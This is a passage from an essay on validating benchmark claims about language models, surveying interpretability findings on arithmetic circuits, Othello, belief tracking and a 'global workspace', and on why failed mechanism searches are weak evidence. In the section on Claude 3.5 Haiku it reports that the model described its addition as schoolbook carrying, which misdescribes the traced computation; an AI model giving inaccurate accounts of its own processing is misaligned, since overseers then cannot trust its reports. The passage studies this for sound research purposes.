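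Lin calls the framework "dual" because it combines validating scores with the standards for inferring cause and effect in experiments. In one study of cultural differences, researchers prompted a model in Chinese when it played Chinese subjects and in English when it played Americans, so any difference in its answers could have come from the language instead of the culture. Both halves also require stable scores, but in another study, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models had seemed to show.

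### One mathematics score and three claims

Suppose model P solves 82% of the 500 problems on a mathematics benchmark and model Q solves 76%. The developer of P could use this result to support three claims.

The first claim is that P ranks above Q on problems of this kind, and the developer can support it without evidence about the models' internal mechanisms. If the problems are a random sample, the six-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. With only 100 problems, the standard error would be about 5.7 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. The developer also has to show that the scoring rule didn't favour P's way of writing answers and that neither model was trained on the problems, which testing both models on new problems of the same kind would help to check.

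The developer might also forecast that P will solve about 82% of the problems in an engineering course. This forecast needs evidence that benchmark scores predict scores on such problems, ideally from several models that have attempted both the benchmark and similar problems. As with ImageNet, models may keep their ranking while their scores fall. If P gets 65% on the course problems and Q gets 58%, the forecast was wrong, but the benchmark ranking was still correct. Internal evidence isn't necessary if the developer can try P on a sample of the course problems. It could help if the problems don't exist yet, because it might show that P relies on a shortcut that works only on the benchmark's format, which would be a reason to doubt the forecast.

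The evidence needed to show that P reasons mathematically depends on what "reasons" means. If it means that P can solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems, the developer needs varied test problems, agreement with other tests of mathematical reasoning, and signs that the scores don't just reflect memorization. Evidence about P's internal mechanisms could support this claim but isn't required.

"Reasons" might instead mean that P reaches its answers through steps that follow from one another. This claim is about the response process, so the developer needs evidence of that process. Changing the numbers in the problems can rule out simple recall of stored answers, but several other processes might also fit the results.

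A causal intervention could narrow down the possible explanations for P's answer. Suppose a problem asks how much fuel a van uses if it travels for 3 hours at 70 kilometres an hour and uses 0.1 litres per kilometre. Solving it step by step gives a distance of 210 kilometres and then a fuel use of 21 litres. If researchers replace P's internal representation of 210 with one of 300 and the answer changes to 30 litres, then P used the distance to get the answer. The result would support the claim for this problem, but the developer would need similar results on many other problems before saying that P reasons mathematically in general.

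### Whether the view leaves the capability undefined

Freiesleben notes that Borsboom and others think the argument view makes validity too broad. They object to mixing measurement with the ethics of using a test, because it becomes hard to say where anyone has established what the test measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka respond by separating the interpretation of a score from decisions based on it. For example, someone might correctly predict from the addition score that a model will get 95% of a shop's invoices right. If all the errors fell on one small supplier, the owner could reasonably refuse to use the model even though the prediction was correct.

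Freiesleben's main objection is that the view gives too little guidance on what a test measures. The developer of P has to find evidence that P reasons mathematically, but gets little help in working out what mathematical reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

Freiesleben and Zezulka answer that a theory of the construct can be one of the assumptions in A. That theory could be a network of relations, a theory of the processes involved or a causal model. This makes the argument view compatible with the network and causal views, but its definitions then have to come from them. They admit that the requirement is hard to meet, because it is unclear how language models arrive at their answers and whether this can be meaningfully compared with human thought.

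Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose that researchers turn a loose "background concept" into a precise "systematized concept" before they build a test and collect scores. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to skip this definition and go straight to the test. Under their proposal, P's developer would have to write down a definition of mathematical reasoning before choosing the 500 problems, and critics could check the problems against that definition.

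Stating a definition doesn't show that it is the right one, though. A developer who defines mathematical reasoning as success on unfamiliar problems can support the claim without examining P's internals. A critic who defines it as working through valid steps can accept all the developer's evidence and still consider the claim unproven. We can use the argument view to show that they are making different claims, but not to decide which of them is using the word "reasoning" correctly.

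## What interpretability has found inside models that score well

A critic who defines reasoning as working through valid steps needs to know what happens inside a model. Researchers can now find this out for a few narrow capabilities, and they know most about addition. Three groups have examined models that add, and none reported the column-by-column carrying of model A. Each found something that looks more like model B, although they describe it differently.

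### Addition by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure or by remembering sums from their training data. They examined four openly available models, concentrating on Llama 3 8B. This model receives text in units called tokens, and every whole number up to 1,000 is one token. In "226 − 68 =", for example, it receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits. To add in columns, the model would first have to recover the digits.

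Nikankin and colleagues looked for the components that matter by running the model on two problems with different answers, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17. They copied one component's activity from the second run into the first and checked how far the output moved from 158 towards 38. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the final position. Most of the remaining computation happens in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process one position at a time. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit of heads and MLPs to its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the model's internal score for the right answer.

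Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for the arithmetic. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the internal scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised those of numbers below 165, only 158 would get a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics", and they regard it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums.

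They tested the idea by disabling neurons. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to some type of rule, such as "the first number is even". Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The drop was partial because several rules support each answer, and because some neurons don't respond to all the problems their rule should cover. Disabling neurons from all the rules that apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the other models, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

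The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had thought it might fail where too few rules apply. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly lower.

There are two reasons for caution about the labels. First, the researchers defined the types of rule by looking at neurons and noting patterns that people can recognise, and they acknowledge that they may have imposed their own categories. Second, about 45% of the neurons that matter for each operation are unique to it, and the rest also matter for at least one of the other three operations. Researchers can separate the circuit for addition from the rest of the model, but that circuit isn't specific to addition.

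### Addition by turning dials

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) offered a seemingly rival account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, a model from 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent single numbers. They found that a short formula approximates a model's activity for a number a:

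helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial with period 10, the hand returns to its starting point every ten numbers, so its position gives the last digit. The dial with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the hand on the dial with period 100 makes a single turn between 0 and 100. The first term, a itself, grows steadily and stretches the circles into a helix. C is a matrix that converts these nine quantities into the thousands of dimensions of the model's activity.

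On this account, a model adds by moving the hands on the dials. To add 47 and 38, it moves the hand on the ten-mark dial 8 marks from 7, past the top, to 5. The hand on the hundred-mark dial moves from 47 to 85. The two-mark dial ends on "odd", and the five-mark dial starts at 2, moves 3 and ends at 0. All four readings are consistent with 85. If the hand on the hundred-mark dial pointed somewhere between 84 and 86, the 5 on the ten-mark dial would still identify the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models add this way because it is more accurate than adding lengths along a line.

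To test whether the models use the helix, they gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 38. They then replaced its activity for 12 with the formula's approximation of 47 and measured how much the internal score for 85 rose. For comparison, they inserted the model's real activity for 47, and also a standard statistical summary of that activity (principal components) with as many dimensions as the helix. They did the same for five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

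| Task | Real activity | Helix | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, a helix described by nine quantities recovers most of the effect of the real activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For multiplication, division and the small equation, the helix does worse than the statistical summary, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models' representation of numbers probably has further structure.

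They then followed the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The crucial step is the one in layers 14 to 18, and nobody has explained it. The textbook identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

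would do the job, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses something of the sort, but they could not isolate the computation.

Their account also fits Llama 3.1 8B least well, although it was the most accurate of the three models at addition, scoring 98.0%. The helix for the sum has a weaker causal role in Llama than in the other two models. They attribute this to a difference in how Llama's MLPs work, and say the dial method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

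### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, computed a sum. They built an approximate copy of the model out of interpretable features and graphed which features influenced which others.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the sum through features for numbers around 36 and around 60, which feed a feature for sums near 92. The second works out the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit feature also becomes active outside exercises, where the addition is needed but not stated as a problem, for example in a citation where a journal's founding year and volume number give the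 year of publication.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from such texts. The reply misdescribes the traced computation, so an evaluator can't get evidence of a response process just by asking the model.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

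The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both teams found that a few attention heads generally bring the two numbers to the final position, where the later MLPs produce the answer. Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe are also periodic. For example, "the first number is even" can be read from the helix's period-2 component. Haiku's last-digit path corresponds to the period-10 component, and its path for the approximate sum corresponds to the linear component or the period-100 component.

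The descriptions also apply to different things, since the helix describes the model's representation and the rules describe what single neurons do with it. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not explain how MLPs build the sum's helix from two other helices, and a large set of partial rules could be at work in that step. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted from earlier research that periodic features matter for addition, but argued that they were only part of a more complex mechanism.

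The two accounts still differ on whether the rules work independently. In the bag of heuristics, each neuron separately adds a small amount to the answer's score, and the order of the neurons doesn't matter. In the dial account, the early MLPs produce a representation of the sum and the later ones read it. The substitution experiments favour the dial account, because inserting a helix for the sum at the final position strongly affects the answer. But the two studies used different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below 100, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so their results can't be assumed to hold for 226 − 68. Running both sets of interventions on one model with the same problems could settle much of the disagreement.

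These findings, like those on the small network that added by a Fourier method, undermine a score only if it is presented as a measure of carrying. They do not explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.5 points more than GPT-J. All three groups studied models that are old or small by present standards, and the open models treat whole numbers as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B, which receives each digit separately, must need a further procedure to combine the digits.

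### Board positions in Othello models

In an early case, researchers found an internal representation in a model trained on the game Othello and only later learned how the model computed it. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. The trained model proposed an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions.

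Li and colleagues trained probes to identify the state of each square from the model's activity, and the probes were right for nearly all squares. They also edited the activity so that a probe would indicate a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves legal on that board. So the model had a representation of the board and used it to predict moves. Neel Nanda and others later found that the representation is simpler if one labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

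In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which argued that the model works out the state of the board from many rules, each about a small part of it. This undermines a stronger reading of the earlier finding, that the model had learned the general rule for flipping discs and applied it everywhere. It doesn't refute the finding itself, because a representation can be real and editable however the model computes it.

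Nikankin and colleagues contrast arithmetic with Othello. Enough local rules can reliably predict legal moves on a board of 64 squares, so a model with a near-perfect score may really play by the rules almost perfectly. They think no such rule is likely to generalise to all possible results in arithmetic. A bag of rules could therefore be a sound basis for saying that a model knows the legal moves of Othello, but a poor one for saying that it can add any two numbers.

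### Keeping track of beliefs in simple stories

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a fairly tidy mechanism for one part of this ability in Llama 3 70B. They used stories in which two characters each put something into a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does.

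Suppose that in a story Nadia fills a jar with rice and Tom fills a tin with tea, and neither sees the other. As the model reads, it internally tags each character, object and content by order of appearance. It stores the tags for "second character" and "second object" together with the word "tea". When asked what Tom believes is in the tin, the model uses the tags for Tom and the tin to find the matching record, then follows a pointer from that record to "tea". If the story says that Nadia can see Tom, another tag links the two characters and lets the model use what Tom did when it answers questions about Nadia. Prakash and colleagues supported this account by swapping the tags between stories and checking that the answers changed as expected.

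This is a discrete mechanism in a fuller sense than the addition circuits, because its parts have describable jobs and work in a definite order. It is also very narrow, since understanding a story in which someone lies, forgets or guesses takes more than a record of who saw what. Lin's example, the test about tactless remarks that LLaMA2-70B passed by tending to call every character ignorant, is also classed as a test of theory of mind. A total score for theory of mind could therefore combine answers from a real tracking procedure with answers from a bias that happened to be right.

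### A shared workspace for reasoning

None of these findings explains "reasoning" as benchmark authors use the word. The most ambitious attempt so far to find a general mechanism is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. They argue that Anthropic's Claude models keep a small set of representations that many different processes can read, and that the models depend on this set for multi-step reasoning they don't write out. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain is available for speech and deliberate thought. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

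Their method starts from the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's activity in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its activity in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would shift the second, and E averages this over positions and a thousand prompts. The matrix, combined with the model's own conversion of final activity into words, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction, which is the change in activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these directions can account for. It never makes up more than about 10% of the variation in activity.

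In one example, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" is strong in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

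Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. Using another method, they found a representation of each intermediate step and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part, which held only 10–15% of the variation, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% once the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space.

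Gurnee and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. As the computation moved through the layers, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the list of words. Other interventions confirmed that the same depths mattered causally. For this problem, the critic who wants valid steps has evidence of them, although the researchers did not show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. The evidence for numbers in general is weaker, because swapping number words often failed. They can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a form that the researchers' method reads badly.

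Suppressing the J-space in Sonnet 4.5 produced the result most directly relevant to benchmarks. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active directions across a band of layers, except any for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but left scores on MMLU, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage at or near normal. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the model's score fell far more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working, presumably because writing let it record intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

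MMLU and the two-step questions could both be taken for tests of reasoning, but in this model one score depends on something that can be removed without much effect on the other. This fits Paquin and Jain's suspicion that MMLU depends heavily on recall, although differences *between* models on MMLU could have other causes.

### Whether the workspace is a mechanism for reasoning

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two named neuroscientists, who helped to develop the original theory, call the finding a landmark. But they point out that the J-space consists of directions in the activity of ordinary neurons, which also carry other information, whereas their theory predicts that brains have specialised workspace neurons. The J-space is therefore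 not a separate reasoning module, although researchers can still identify it mathematically and suppress it. The neuroscientists also suspect that the models have limited access to their own processing, and they cite the earlier finding that a model's description of how it did addition had little to do with the method it used.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in the same collection, question the comparison for a different reason. In the traditional theory, a workspace connects specialised modules, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found clearly separate ones. If a model instead consists of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees, Butlin and colleagues find it less clear what "broadcasting" to all of them means. They accept that the evidence points to a privileged stream of representations but don't consider the case for a global workspace conclusive.

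Gurnee and colleagues say that models use the workspace for flexible reasoning and bypass it for automatic tasks. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't. Under that definition, the claim that only flexible tasks need the workspace would be true whatever the experiments showed. Experiments can test the claim only if someone first classifies the tasks on other grounds, which is fairly easy for two-step questions but, as the researchers acknowledge, not for many tasks of practical interest.

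They also haven't found what brings a representation into the workspace, or how a model binds several together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is a property of which, and a full account of reasoning would have to explain how the model connects them.

Some of the findings have outside support. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated part of the work on a model with public weights for his commentary, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a walk-through of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. The experiments on Claude are harder to check because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. The neuroscientists corresponded with one of the researchers while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions, so their comments were not a blind review.

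### Reasoning in general

Recent surveys of the field don't report a mechanism for reasoning as a whole. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of a widening gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They write that as models grow, "reasoning emerges that we cannot yet trace". The language-model circuits in their short history of the field perform small tasks: continuing a repeated pattern, choosing the correct one of two names, and, in toy models, adding numbers.

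The question may be part of the problem. Cirillo and colleagues define an internal mechanism as a causal relationship between components and inputs *for a given model behaviour*. Answering 36 + 59 correctly is one such behaviour, and naming the number of legs on a spider is another. "Reasoning" covers thousands of behaviours, so researchers have to choose some of them before they can search for a mechanism. That choice would already decide much of what "reasoning" means, which is what the developer and the critic couldn't agree on.

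So far, researchers have found narrow mechanisms, as in belief tracking, and unexpected ones, as in addition and Othello. Cases where an expected mechanism is truly absent are much rarer, and the best candidate is column carrying in Llama 3 8B. A circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's arithmetic performance consists, in its later layers, largely of neurons that follow other rules, which leaves little for a carrying procedure to do. Researchers could draw that conclusion because they had found the mechanism the model uses instead. Nobody has found the mechanisms that produce reasoning as a whole, so researchers can't yet conclude that an expected one is missing.

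## Whether a failed search shows that no mechanism exists

A failed search is strong evidence of absence only if the search would probably have succeeded had the mechanism been there. Suppose researchers look inside a model for a discrete mechanism that carries digits, and beforehand they give its existence a probability of 0.5. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that their method finds such a mechanism in a model that has one. Assume for now that the method never gives a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mechanism exists after a null result is

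P = 0.5(1 − d) / (0.5(1 − d) + 0.5) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If 500 of 1,000 models have the mechanism, a method with a 30% detection rate finds it in 150 of them and misses it in 350. The search also finds nothing in the 500 models without the mechanism, so the probability that a model has the mechanism despite a failed search is 350/850, or about 0.41. A method with a 90% detection rate misses only 50, which lowers the probability to 50/550, or about 0.09.

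False alarms make a null result even weaker evidence that no mechanism exists. If the 30% method also reports a mechanism in 30% of the models that have none, the null results come from 350 models of each kind, and the probability stays at 0.5. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses reported brain regions that predicted social emotions.

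### How often searches find what is there

Nobody knows how often a search finds the mechanisms that exist in a large language model, because measuring this would require already knowing what the model contains. Researchers therefore plant a known mechanism in a model and test whether their methods find it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in real models, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active, recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. A failed search with a detection rate of 8% lowers the probability that a mechanism exists from 0.5 to 0.48, while one with a detection rate of 43% lowers it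 to 0.36.

These averages don't show the large difference between common and rare features. The autoencoders recovered almost none of the rare ones. A failed search is therefore very weak evidence against a feature for an unusual case, though it could be strong evidence against one that should be active all the time. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. When all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them, while another kind of autoencoder recovered 3 out of 3,200.

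The usual quality checks did not reveal this. All four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the uneven data, however many true features they had found. Korznikov and colleagues then built autoencoders for real language models, with important parts fixed at or held close to random values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their entries were (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well researchers could use them to edit the model (0.73 against 0.72).

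Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built a test for circuits, *InterpBench*, by training 86 small networks to follow known algorithms. During training, swapping the activity of a designated component had to change the output as the algorithm predicted, and swapping any other component had to leave the output unchanged. They tried five search methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect, separated true connections from false ones better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth. Every network contained a circuit, so the test couldn't measure how often a method reports one where there is none, which is the rate needed for the calculation above.

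Gupta and colleagues regard their networks as an easy case because each is tiny and does only one thing, so a method that fails on them will probably fail on large models too. *Pando* (2026) makes the same argument about language models trained to follow a planted decision rule. If so, detection rates from planted mechanisms are too optimistic. But a planted mechanism can be harder to find than a natural one with methods that rely on gradients, which estimate how much a small internal change would affect the output. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfection.

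### Necessity, sufficiency and backups

Once researchers have a candidate part, they can disable it or run it alone. Let m be a model's performance on a task. Two scores compare the results with the full model and with a model in which every part is disabled:

necessity = (m(full) − m(part disabled)) / (m(full) − m(all disabled))

sufficiency = (m(part alone) − m(all disabled)) / (m(full) − m(all disabled))

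The necessity score is the share of performance lost when the part is disabled. If a model gets 90% of its sums right, 10% with everything disabled and 30% with only the part disabled, the necessity score is (90 − 30)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. If the part alone gets 74% right, the sufficiency score is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.8. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call the sufficiency score "faithfulness" in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

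A backup component makes the necessity score too low. Suppose part P performs a task and part Q takes over if P fails. Disabling P lowers the model's accuracy only from 90% to 82%, so P's necessity score is 8/80, or 0.1. Disabling Q alone changes nothing, so its score is 0. A researcher who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. But disabling both lowers accuracy to 10%, which gives them a joint score of 1.

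Something like this happens in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a model recalling facts, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's internal score. If disabling the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

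*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains such cases differently. In the intact model, some parts act as counterweights, pushing against an answer in proportion to how hard other parts push for it. In the example, a counterweight might subtract 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5. Disabling the head removes both effects, so the score again falls by 0.2, but no other part has compensated for the loss. In a task that involved completing a sentence with one of two names, all seven heads that fitted the proposed pattern were counterweights. A low necessity score may hide a second mechanism if there is a backup, but if there is only a counterweight, the score correctly measures the head's net effect. Researchers can find out which they have by looking for the opposing push in the intact model.

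Disabling a part can also make it look more important than it is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted zebra finches' singing, but the birds recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream. Similar disruption may explain why GPT-2's performance fell to chance when Chen and colleagues deleted one of two sub-networks that could each do the task.

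One remedy is to compare several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice in which neurons on both sides of the brain kept track of a planned movement. Activity recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the task ended. Together, these results suggest that the two sides are partly redundant and can restore each other's activity.

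Sufficiency scores have a related problem, because researchers test a circuit alone by replacing the signals from the rest of the model, which gives the circuit unfamiliar inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size that four automatic methods had found in ordinary language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts received the higher score. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings that they chose from these and other tests.

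Many of those errors were small, with the preferred circuit worse by only one or two percentage points on average, measured on 100 prompts. The errors became serious when Geng and colleagues replaced the missing signals with zeros instead of activity from other prompts. On a task that requires naming a later year than the one given, the share of wrong rankings among circuits they had edited themselves rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of about 26 points. They also judged which circuit was better by running circuits with replaced signals, which is an imperfect guide to how the intact model works. Still, automatic methods use scores like these to decide which connections to keep, so a search can find the right circuit and discard it.

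### Several explanations for one network

A search can also find more than one explanation that meets its criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively, trained on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

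Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, taking two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched the algorithms' steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always had the same effect. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

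As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks on toy tasks. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but could not check its earlier layers. Nobody has counted the valid circuits in a language model. A language model does many things at once, which might leave fewer explanations for each, but it is also much larger, which might allow more.

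The counts mostly weaken claims to have found *the* mechanism, but they also affect claims that a mechanism is absent. Column carrying in Llama 3 8B seemed absent because researchers had found a different mechanism that accounted for nearly all of the model's arithmetic. In the XOR network, finding one algorithm would have been a poor reason to rule out the other, since both matched perfectly. To strengthen the case against carrying, researchers would need to test for it directly, for example by trying to change a carried digit and checking whether the answer changes by ten.

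### Features that change between runs

Researchers often search for a feature in only one trained autoencoder, but another training run might give a different answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders, which did best at recovering planted features, were less stable across runs than an older kind, so recovery and stability need to be tested separately.

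If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, five independent runs will all miss it about 17% of the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and its predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text and had little effect individually. But groups of unstable features covered the same small regions of the model's activity from run to run, so different runs had divided the same structure in different ways. Failing to find a feature is therefore weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent than failing to find a region, and a search for "the carry feature" could fail in a model that represents the carry consistently.

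### Claimed mechanisms as constructs

A claim to have found a mechanism needs validation too. Interpretability researchers call some attention heads "name movers" because they seem to copy the right name into the answer. Researchers can measure how much a head raises a name's internal score, but the claim that its job is to move names is an interpretation. The website Mechanistic Validity treats such labels as constructs that need the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted for traits like anxiety.

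The model case is the induction head, an attention head that finds the last place where the current word appeared and attends to the word that came next. The label is tied to that attention pattern, a helper head in an earlier layer, better predictions on repeated text and a sudden change in the error during training. Researchers can test each of these links separately. A circuit linked only to the behaviour that led to its discovery just redescribes the data.

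Campbell and Fiske's comparisons also apply. Two search methods with different assumptions should find mostly the same components. If one finds 26 heads, another finds 24, and 20 are in both, they share 20 of 30 distinct heads, or 0.67, which Mechanistic Validity counts as strong agreement. The circuit should also do worse on a related task than on its own. If its sufficiency score is 0.9 on its own task and 0.3 on the related one, its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. A selectivity near zero suggests that the circuit consists of general components that many tasks use.

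*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the causal evidence they need. For example, researchers studying a model that refuses harmful requests might show that some internal activity correlates with refusal. They might show that changing the activity changes how often the model refuses the prompts they tried. Or they might claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, but none of them shows that the activity is the only route to refusal.

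Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper shows that changing some activity affects the output, then calls that activity "the" circuit. The figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", and they accept that much of such wording may be habit in the field rather than overclaiming.

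They also stress that what researchers can learn about a model depends on what they do to it. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Even careful weighing has a detection rate of zero for magnetism, so finding no difference in weight is not evidence that the filings are magnetically alike.

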